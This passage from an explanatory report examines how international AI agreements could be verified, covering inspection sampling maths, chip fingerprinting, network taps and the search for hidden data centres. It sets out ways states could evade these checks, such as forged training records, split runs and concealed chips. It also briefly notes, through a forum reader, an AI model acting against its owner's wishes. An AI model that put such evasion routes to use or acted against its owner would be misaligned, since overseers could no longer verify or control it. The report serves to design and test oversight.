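The resulting coverage is thin for the largest category, plants making other organic chemicals. If each of these 4,441 plants had the same chance of selection, it could expect a visit about once every 32 years. If ten of them were in violation, a year's inspections would have a 27% chance of including at least one. A 90% chance would take about 913 inspections, nearly seven times as many as the OPCW carried out. Random visits at this rate may deter a company that would lose a lot from exposure, but they can't rule out a handful of violating plants.

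Inspectors may also miss a violation during a visit. They took and analysed chemical samples at only six of the 200 plants. They recorded no uncertainties about compliance in 2024, although 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

The inspections did find many mistakes in the declarations. After 108 of the 200, inspectors recommended that the state provide more information, and three plants turned out not to be subject to inspection. Trade records were worse, with discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states that were large enough to require reporting. With so many discrepancies, a deliberate diversion would be hard to spot in the paperwork. A verifier who compared chip manufacturers' sales with the chips in declared data centres could have the same trouble unless sellers and buyers reported in the same format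 and used the same serial numbers.

If a member state suspects a particular site, it can demand a challenge inspection, but none did so in 2024.

### Would these methods work for AI?

A list of every chip in a data centre would resemble the IAEA's list of containers, and inspectors could check an entry quickly by reading a serial number. But while inspectors can tell directly whether plutonium is missing by weighing a container, they could not detect a forbidden training run by checking serial numbers, because the run doesn't remove any chips. To check a training cap, they would also need the register of computing jobs and a way to test its entries that is as reliable as weighing a container.

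Daily mailbox declarations could stop an operator from inventing its list of jobs after learning of a visit. They would take little extra work, since data centres already track jobs to allocate chips and bill customers. But an operator could still file false entries every day, so inspectors would need to compare some entries with evidence from the chips.

Unique identifiers would help inspectors detect borrowing. Suppose a state has diverted 1,000 chips from one data centre and brings in another 1,000 from elsewhere before inspectors arrive. The total would be correct, but inspectors who compared serial numbers with the list would find 1,000 chips in the wrong place. A printed label is easy to copy, however. A secret key inside the chip would be harder to imitate, as long as nobody extracted it.

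A freeze before an inspection is easy to enforce on the movement of chips but much harder to enforce on computing work. An operator could hardly remove thousands of chips unnoticed during a day's notice, especially if inspectors had already installed cameras. But it could stop a training run within seconds, delete the files and use the same chips to answer customers' questions. At an inference-only site, workers could unplug forbidden cables before the inspectors arrived. A useful freeze would therefore have to stop the operator from deleting records, changing software or rewiring chips, and equipment already on site would have to enforce it from the moment of notice. It would also be more disruptive than keeping missiles at a base for a day, because a commercial data centre's customers expect it to keep running.

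Negotiators would also need an equivalent of the significant quantity, such as the 7.2 million chip-hours of the illustrative training run. But 8 kg of plutonium will make as large an explosion in 20 years as it would today, while a given amount of computing may produce a much more capable model as training methods improve. Faster chips would also do the same work in fewer chip-hours.

The fewer sites a violation requires, the more sites inspectors must visit to detect it. If a forbidden training run needed ten of the 200 sites, inspectors would have to visit 41 to have a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If better training methods halved the computing needed, so that five sites were enough, they would have to visit 74 for the same chance. An agreement that fixed the number of visits but not the detection probability would become weaker with each such improvement, even if both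 sides kept to its terms.

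## How would inspectors sample chips and computing records?

A training run leaves no visible trace on the chips, so inspectors can find it afterwards only if something in the data centre recorded it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips keep this record and that inspectors check a random sample of the chips. The scheme is only a design, and it depends on solutions to several technical problems that Shavit leaves to others.

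### Fingerprints in a chip's memory

A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so developers split them up and put a piece on each. The chips update their pieces after every training step, so at any moment each chip's memory contains a current part of the model. Shavit's scheme relies on this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, called firmware, pauses the work and copies the weights in memory to the owner's storage. The chip keeps a hash of the copy, the kind of short code described earlier for sealed draws. The hash serves as a fingerprint of the weights.
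2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and copies of the whole model saved at intervals.
3. The owner regularly reports the fingerprints to the verifier, along with hashes of the matching transcripts.
4. Inspectors draw chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
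5. The owner feeds the transcripts into a computer that both sides trust. The computer reruns parts of them to see whether they really lead to the fingerprints, then tests whether the training followed the rules.

The weights on a chip have to be copied at random moments, because an owner who could predict the moments would load harmless weights just before each copy. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so inspectors have to examine chips in person. Owners who do not want inspectors in their buildings could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

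### The number of chips to inspect

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must examine to have a probability p of finding at least one fingerprint from a forbidden run:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the number of chips inspected in each round, and Tₘ is the number of days between rounds.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP, and a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day. H/a is therefore the number of chip-days the run needs.
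- T is the length of the run in days, so H/(aT) is the number of chips it occupies.
- C is the total number of chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part.
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. The chance that it saves none during a round is e^(−f·Tₘ), and one minus this is the chance that there is something to find.

Multiplying the last two chances gives the probability that a single draw exposes the run. The ratio of logarithms is the number of draws needed to reach probability p, and Tₘ/T spreads these draws over the rounds during the run.

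One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same size as the illustrative run in this report. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the top speed of an Nvidia H100. The run then takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips working for a year. If there are ten million chips, a random draw picks one of the 314 about once in 32,000 tries. With one fingerprint every ten days and a round every 30 days, a chip has a 95% chance of having saved at least one, so a draw succeeds about once in 33,500 tries. For a 90% chance of detection:

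log(0.1) / log(1 − 1/33,500) ≈ 77,000 chips a year

That is about 6,300 chips a round, and less than 1% of all chips over the year.

Shavit defines H as the computing done after a run reaches the legal limit, because weights saved before that point don't prove a violation: the owner might have stopped in time. The 90% therefore applies to runs at least twice as large as the limit. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the verifier wanted to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, H would be half as large and inspectors would need about 154,000 chips a year.

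The estimate also assumes that chips train at top speed, which overstates the number of inspections needed. Chips rarely reach that speed in training, so a real run would occupy more of them. If the illustrative run used 10,000 chips for 30 days at 40% of top speed, inspectors would need only about 29,000 inspections a year.

An owner would gain little by slowing the run down. If half as many chips worked for twice as long, each round would be less likely to include one of them, but there would be twice as many rounds. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time would not help either, because the run would produce the same number of fingerprints, spread over more chips.

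### Why low limits are expensive

Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but the stock is probably larger than that now. Epoch AI's estimates, described earlier, suggest a rough world total equivalent to about 58 million H100s, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. This figure assumes that the five largest data centres on Epoch AI's list are each as powerful as Colossus 2, so that together they equal 7.5 million H100s. These five have 28% of the power capacity on the list, and the list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power.

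The table applies Shavit's equation to 10 million and 50 million H100s, with the same 90% chance of detection. Only the total computing power affects the result, so 25 million chips that were twice as fast would need as many inspections as 50 million H100s.

| Size of the run, H | Inspections a year, ten million H100s | Inspections a year, 50 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 764,000 | 3.8 million |
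| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 77,000 | 386,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,500 | 7,600 |

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 32 H100s for a year, so inspectors are looking for very few chips among millions. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place. At that rate, eight inspectors could look for runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP among 50 million H100s. Looking for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3,800 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Sampling is therefore practical for the largest runs but not for much smaller ones.

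### Several owners with a few chips each

Inspectors may also miss a run if they check owners one at a time. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s used 314 of them for the run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would need to examine 771 of its chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. If ten companies of that size each lent about 31 chips to the run instead, and inspectors examined 771 chips at only one of them, the chance of detection would fall to about 21%.

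A government could order its companies to do this. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined stock. In the example, examining 771 chips at each of the ten companies would again give inspectors a 90% chance, but would require ten times as many inspections.

### Baker's estimate for 2.5 billion chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether chip inspections would be much more expensive than nuclear ones. Baker simplifies Shavit's equation by leaving out the small chance that a chip has no fingerprint:

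inspections a year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the total number of chips, M is the number needed for a serious violation, and F is how many times a year inspectors repeat the sample. Baker assumes one sample a year, a 90% chance of detection and 2.5 billion chips, a figure deliberately set far above actual production. Inspectors would then have to examine about 580,000 chips if a violation takes 10,000 chips working for a year, or 58,000 if it takes 100,000.

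For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in their stocktaking and check another 25,000 seals. A world with 2.5 billion AI chips would have a larger economy to pay for inspections. Baker concludes that the burden relative to the economy would be less than ten times the IAEA's and might be smaller, but warns that the calculations are very rough.

These numbers look low for such a large stock because Baker is looking for much larger violations. At Shavit's chip speed, 10,000 chips perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would need to examine about 18 million of 2.5 billion chips to find the 314-chip run.

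As with sites, the number of inspections grows in proportion to the total number of chips. If a violation requires 10,000 chips, inspectors have to examine about one chip in 4,300. Even if each inspection put 100 chips out of use for a day, owners would lose only about 0.006% of their computing time.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

A fingerprint is useful only if inspectors can identify the training run that produced it. The owner supplies a transcript of the run, but it could be false, and rerunning all the training would take as much computing as the original. Shavit would instead rerun a few segments. The trusted computer loads one saved copy of the model, repeats the training steps that follow and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two must match closely but not exactly, because small hardware differences accumulate over many steps.

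The method comes from research on "proof of learning", which was meant to let developers prove that they had trained a model. Other researchers later found ways to fool the original version with forged records. A state hiding a forbidden run would be harder to catch than an ordinary forger, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing for the forgery than for the run itself. Shavit treats designing a check that can withstand such forgery as an unsolved problem.

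Choosing segments at random is a weak defence if the owner falsified only one of them. A verifier that reran 50 segments out of 1,000 would have a 5% chance of including the falsified one. The owner might therefore have to report how far the weights moved between saved copies, so that the verifier could choose segments with suspicious jumps.

Shavit also suggests making owners lock in their data and settings before training starts. They can't yet know what fingerprints the chips will save, so they can't prepare a false transcript that would produce them. But this is difficult in some kinds of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the data do not exist in advance.

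### Recording network traffic

Shavit's scheme needs chips with firmware and security features that rival states can trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes a design for chips already in use. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya considers it almost impossible for rival states to trust the same complex chip, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. The design instead monitors the cables connecting a group of AI servers to the outside.

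Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre:

1. The question and the answer pass through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap calculates hashes of the copied traffic and sends only these to the verifier.
2. The owner keeps the traffic itself, or a way of reproducing it, and a list that explains which computing job each part belongs to.
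3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching traffic to a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set reruns the job and checks the answer.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short result, such as a statement that these hashes raised no concern.

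As with a mailbox declaration, the owner can't change its account after learning what the verifier will check. If the owner can't supply matching traffic, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment that carries information between the devices. Cankaya uses simple optical parts, such as splitters made by fusing two glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends out. The owner can then recalculate the hashes to check whether the tap is leaking secrets.

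Training is harder to monitor this way because the chips exchange most of their data with one another, and little of it crosses the cables to the outside. A verifier would have to tap the much faster internal cables or treat a whole training cluster as one monitored group. Cankaya expects taps on internal cables to record only random samples because there is so much traffic.

### Work missing from the records

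Rerunning recorded jobs will not reveal a job that the owner never recorded. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore combine reruns with measurements of the whole site. Power meters and other sensors help estimate how much computing the chips did, and the verifier compares this estimate with the total for the declared jobs.

The comparison leaves a margin of uncertainty that a state could exploit. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days, as much as the illustrative training run needs. If the declared jobs account for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 are too few for the run, but ten such sites together would have enough.

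An owner could also hide work by overstating how long a job took. If a job took six hours but the owner reported ten, the other four would be free for hidden work. Rerunning the job would confirm its answer without revealing the false duration. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need methods for estimating how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw.

### The limits of sampling records

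Computers can check records without inspectors visiting each chip, so a verifier can use large samples. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. This holds for any number of records, provided that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

But a small share of a huge amount of computing can still be large. If the records covered 50 million H100s, 0.1% of the work would equal the output of 50,000 of them. At Shavit's chip speed, these could complete a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. To rule out such a run, the verifier would need a sample that grew with the total amount of computing, as in Shavit's equation.

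Cankaya gives another example using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an owner prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. Such proofs could one day replace the sealed room. In one test, a processor took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 processors could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A data centre with 200,000 processors might answer 17 billion requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Nearly five million requests a day could still break the rules without exceeding that limit.

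Inspectors would run a new audit every day, though, and each would have a 95% chance of finding a violation on this scale. Frequent sampling of records is therefore much more likely to expose a forbidden service that runs every day than to expose a single short job.

### When one detected cheat is enough

Cankaya argues that verification does not need to make cheating impossible. Unlike a hacker who doesn't mind being noticed and can keep trying after failed attempts, a state that wants to remain in an agreement while secretly breaking it loses if the verifier detects it even once. Cryptographers call this kind of cheater a covert adversary, and the risk of exposure can deter it, as in the inspection games described earlier.

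Even if each day's checks had only a 5% chance of exposing a cheat, the chance of exposing it within 90 days would be 99%. As with repeated site visits, this assumes that the checks are independent, but Cankaya notes that a state could build a copy of the verification system and practise in secret until it found a reliable way around the checks.

The argument also assumes that the cheaters are governments or companies. In the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the forum version of the draft, one reader pointed out that the prospect of getting caught might not deter an AI model acting against its owner's wishes. Its traffic could also match the recorded hashes, since they show what the model did whether or not its owner wanted it.

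Other readers questioned whether the checks would work in practice. One argued that exact reruns would force data centres to control all the software they use, and that this burden would drive both honest and forbidden work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that many common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all previous steps. Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Another objection was that the system can't monitor data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya accepts this as a separate problem.

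### Telling an error from a violation

Detecting one cheat is enough only if the verifier can distinguish it from an innocent fault. Cankaya gives the example of a hash that does not match because a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. If the verifier dismisses such mismatches as faults, a cheating state can use the same excuse, but if it treats each one as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

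Suppose a verifier makes 3,000 checks to find out whether 0.1% of the records are false, and honest records also fail the check 0.1% of the time. A compliant owner would have three failures on average, and an owner who had falsified 0.1% of its records would have about six. If the verifier investigated whenever it found seven or more failures, it would investigate about 3% of compliant owners and only 39% of cheating ones.

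With 30,000 checks, compliant owners would average 30 failures and cheating owners 60. If the verifier investigated every owner with 41 or more failures, it would catch over 99% of the cheating owners and investigate only about 3% of the compliant ones. So a verifier can compensate for random errors with a larger sample, but only if it knows how often they occur. An owner could undermine this by using unreliable equipment while the two sides measured the normal error rate, then cheating later.

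Some checks require judgement as well as arithmetic, such as deciding whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya suggests that AI programs could read the sampled records and make these decisions. Readers of the draft expected these programs to raise many false alarms. A cheating state could then commit violations without pushing the number of alarms above its usual level, and the verifier might learn to ignore the alarms.

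Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends by identifying either a fault or a deliberate violation. The draft does not say what these investigations would involve. One reader objected that no procedure could fully make up for a high false alarm rate, since the rate limits how confidently anyone can blame a failure on cheating.

### Tests of recomputation

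Reruns can produce different answers even when nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

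In a test with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, Cankaya reproduced the original results exactly by adding the numbers in the same order as the chip had. The owner would need to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the number of requests changes during normal use. The program that reproduces the results is an unoptimized proof of concept.

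Cankaya describes *DiFR*, a method that doesn't need an exact match and instead uses statistics to judge whether a model produced an answer as claimed. It can detect, for example, that an operator used a version of the model with less precise weights. A third method, Verde, makes different types of Nvidia chips produce identical results by fixing the order of the arithmetic.

These tests show that rerunning inference is technically possible. For a treaty, negotiators would also need to know how often honest work fails the check in a busy data centre, and how often work forged by a skilled opponent passes. Cankaya says the system must be tested to find its typical false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on it.

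The other parts are at different stages:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by chips | Some security features in current chips | Chips that rival states can trust, and a reliable way to tell training from other work |
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 that record traffic at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A version that two rival states have tested and can both rely on |
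| Reruns of training | Early proof-of-learning methods | A method that resists forgery by the original developer |
| Sealed room | Similar systems for checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design | A working version for AI |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for models with 13 billion weights | Affordable proofs for the largest models that also reproduce rounding exactly |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip-based and the cable-based methods until research has made substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects and trials in which experts try to defeat the equipment. Such trials could also measure q, the chance that an inspection recognises a violation. Shavit's equation effectively sets q at 100% for any chip that has saved a fingerprint from the forbidden run. If inspectors recognised only half of these fingerprints, they would need to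 examine about 154,000 chips a year instead of 77,000.

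## When does a sample fail to support a conclusion?

In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would draw chips from a directory of every chip and its owner. In the running example, they draw sites from a declared list of 200. Sampling can't catch a violation if the chip or site involved is missing from the list, however many visits inspectors make. After the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors discovered how much undeclared work Iraq had been doing.

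### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. Its main declared site was Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year to check the research reactors' fuel against Iraq's declarations.

During the 1980s, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. Its engineers did some of this work in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not enter. They also built a plant with large electromagnets at Tarmiya, an undeclared site. The declared fuel stayed in place, and inspectors kept confirming this. The IAEA could in principle demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it would have needed a reason to suspect a particular place.

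After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make one weapon from the declared fuel, some of which contained highly enriched uranium. This violation would have taken place at a listed site, but Iraq hoped to extract the uranium between two inspections. Bombing in January 1991 ended the attempt. After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to admit inspectors to any site, and they uncovered the enrichment programme within months. Baker concludes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this led governments to greatly strengthen the system.

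The main reform was the Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more than their nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter those buildings at short notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to look for particles of enriched uranium, which may remain long after the equipment is gone. Under the older agreements, asking to visit an undeclared site came close to an accusation. Baker notes that such requests are politically much easier under the protocol.

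Baker found no known major failure of the system with the protocol in place. This is encouraging, but states are known to have attempted only a few serious violations, and an undiscovered programme would not appear in the record. Baker also counts four states with undeclared nuclear sites and reports that in three of them the IAEA learned of the sites mainly from intelligence tips. Governments give these tips voluntarily, so inspectors depend on what other states know and are willing to share.

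### Finding a hidden data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data centre can be before existing methods stop finding it. They think satellites can reliably detect unconcealed sites that draw more than 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. The main clue is the cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary at smaller sites. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to complete the illustrative training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

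| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Other buildings that have it | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger ones | 30 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 300 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | About 8 years |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. But these were known sites that nobody had tried to conceal. Searching a whole country would also produce false alarms. If the program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads to follow up.

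Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could hide a data centre by burying it or pumping its heat into a lake, but they consider infrared images promising because so much heat is hard to mask. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one showing the cooling systems and substations of a large bitcoin mine in Texas. However, the company already knew where the mine was, and an image of heat does not reveal what the computers are calculating. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

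Electricity records are another clue, since data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW, so a 10 MW data centre could pass as a small mine. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a state could avoid the public grid by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

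Sales records show how many chips might be missing, but not where they are. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a verifier could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Finding the buildings that hold the chips is harder, but public searches are improving. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. The more recent figure is 46%.

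Smuggled chips can be missing from these records. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because investigators have detected an unknown share of the smuggling, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%. One percent of the median estimate, or 6,600 H100s, could complete the illustrative run in about 45 days. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit networks, reported that chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

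Smugglers had to evade the US government, but under an AI agreement both governments would help trace chips. However, a government that decided to cheat would have far more resources than a smuggler for hiding chips.

People who work on a hidden data centre may also report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, recommends interviewing researchers, hardware sellers and air-conditioning technicians. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up whistleblower programmes quickly but consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are. If each of 200 insiders independently had a 1% chance of reporting the site, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 insiders, the chance would be only 18%, and a state would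 choose its most loyal people, who are less likely to report it.

Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. After Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million for misusing customers' funds, the three whistleblowers who had exposed it received $83 million. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a state could stop employees from contacting the verifier, and suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

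Several methods together are more likely to find a site than any one of them. If satellites, power records and informants each had a 50% chance of revealing it, and their failures were independent, the combined chance would be 87.5%. But an underground site inside a power plant could evade both satellites and power records, so multiplying the chances of failure would overstate the chance of finding it.

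### How many missing chips matter?

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has tried to estimate how much computing power a state could hide. In its scenario *Plan A*, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

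The other 1.5% of the world's roughly 58 million H100s would be about 870,000 chips, enough to complete the illustrative run in just over eight hours. But the AI Futures Project is mainly worried about a much larger danger, that a secret programme will overtake the monitored ones and give a state a decisive advantage. It calculates that this would take more than a decade with so few chips. The same number of missing chips would therefore make a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP unenforceable but might be tolerable under an agreement meant to prevent a decisive advantage.

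Such estimates are very uncertain. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes a more detailed result from the group. If China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

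Inspectors are more likely to notice missing chips if they draw their sample from manufacturers' records instead of the state's declaration. Suppose manufacturers have sold a state a million chips, and it has moved 10,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the sales records and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the state can't show them. If only 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 serial numbers to have the same chance.

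According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. If the other 50,000 were missing, a random sample of ten serial numbers from the imported chips would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The allegation remains unproven, and the chips may have been elsewhere for an innocent reason. Smuggled chips go missing from the place where they were first sold, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers in every country that buys chips.

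A sample drawn from records can't reveal chips that never entered them, such as those from a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such factories infeasible for now. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip starting at the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

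### When one violation is enough

Even a complete list of sites does not help much if one violation defeats the purpose of the agreement, since inspecting 20 of 200 sites at random has only a 10% chance of finding a single violating site. A copied model is an extreme case. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it also leaves the original unchanged, whereas stealing plutonium leaves a container lighter.

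Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring it closely. *Plan A* proposes searching everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices and making the network connection so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. At 2,000 bytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 32 years.

Such a slow connection is practical for a research site but not for a public service. If a million people each read answers at 30 bytes a second, the connection has to carry 30 million bytes a second. At that rate, someone could send out the whole file in less than 19 hours. Security staff would then have to check what data leaves the site as well as limit the amount.

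The thief would also need chips to run the copy, but a small number might be enough. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty would monitor groups of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s. At about one kilowatt per H100, the ratio in their analysis, 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to detect.

Negotiators can choose rules for training runs that a violator would have to break in many places. Suppose a state has 200,000 chips and operators must wire them into groups of 128, with only slow connections between groups, as in the inference-only sites described earlier. A violator would have to rewire at least 79 of the 1,563 groups to connect 10,000 chips. Inspectors would need to examine only about 45 randomly chosen groups for a 90% chance of finding a rewired one. If the rule capped training runs but did not limit the wiring, the violator could do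 everything at one site, and inspectors would have to visit 180 of the 200 sites for the same chance of finding it.

The advantage disappears if the state can restore the wiring before inspectors arrive, so the verifier would need seals or cameras on the cables. Better training methods could also let separate groups work together over slow connections. Negotiators would then have to tighten the limit or find a different rule.

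### Violations that a visit cannot reveal

An inspector who reaches the right site will still miss a violation that looks the same as permitted work. In the calculations above, q is then zero, so the detection probability is also zero, even if inspectors visit every site every day.

Further training of a finished model, known as post-training, comes close to this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft treaty would forbid post-training above 10²³ FLOP. At the speed assumed in the illustrative run, 100 chips could do that much work in 30 days. In a data centre with 10,000 chips used to answer customers' questions, the post-training would be 1% of the total work, so a power meter would have to be extremely accurate to detect it.

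Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to identify work from power consumption alone when a state is trying to deceive the verifier. They think it might become feasible if temporary access to the operator's code let inspectors record the power consumption of known jobs. A verifier could also rerun sampled records, as described earlier, but this can't check work that no one recorded.

When models are tested before release, as the United States and China have discussed, a state could let inspectors test a harmless model and then give its users a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected part of a chip that runs only mutually approved code. The chip could confirm that the tested weights and code match those in use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government. Even a test of the right model may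 miss a dangerous ability, because researchers are still learning how to test models well.

Research ideas leave even less evidence at a data centre. A researcher can devise a better training method on paper, test it in a small experiment and pass it on in conversation. If an agreement banned such research, inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them and found that only two included monitoring where researchers work. Baker and colleagues note that the reliability of interviews depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could abuse them.

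Negotiators can sometimes replace a rule that inspectors cannot check with one that they can. It is hard to tell what a chip is calculating but much easier to tell whether it is switched off. The draft treaty would require operators to switch off hardware whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors would continuously check that it stayed off. This rule would work even for a computation that leaves no trace, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

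### Violations that move, and visits that states refuse

Inspectors can also miss a visible violation if the state removes the evidence before they get in. In June 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence asked to enter a military site near Fallujah in Iraq. Guards kept them out while a convoy of trucks left with the magnets from the enrichment programme. The inspectors photographed the trucks, even though the guards fired warning shots.

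Iraq could not hide the movement of its uranium-enrichment magnets from inspectors because the magnets were enormous. An AI developer, however, could move computing work to another site over a cable, and inspectors would find the same racks and chips as before. Ghana's political parties similarly moved fraud away from election observers. The best remedy is to combine surprise visits with equipment already on site that records any stop, deletion or transfer.

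The state may also refuse access. In 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, because it suspected that the country was hiding nuclear waste there. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal led the IAEA to report North Korea to the UN Security Council, but inspectors still did not learn what was at the two sites.

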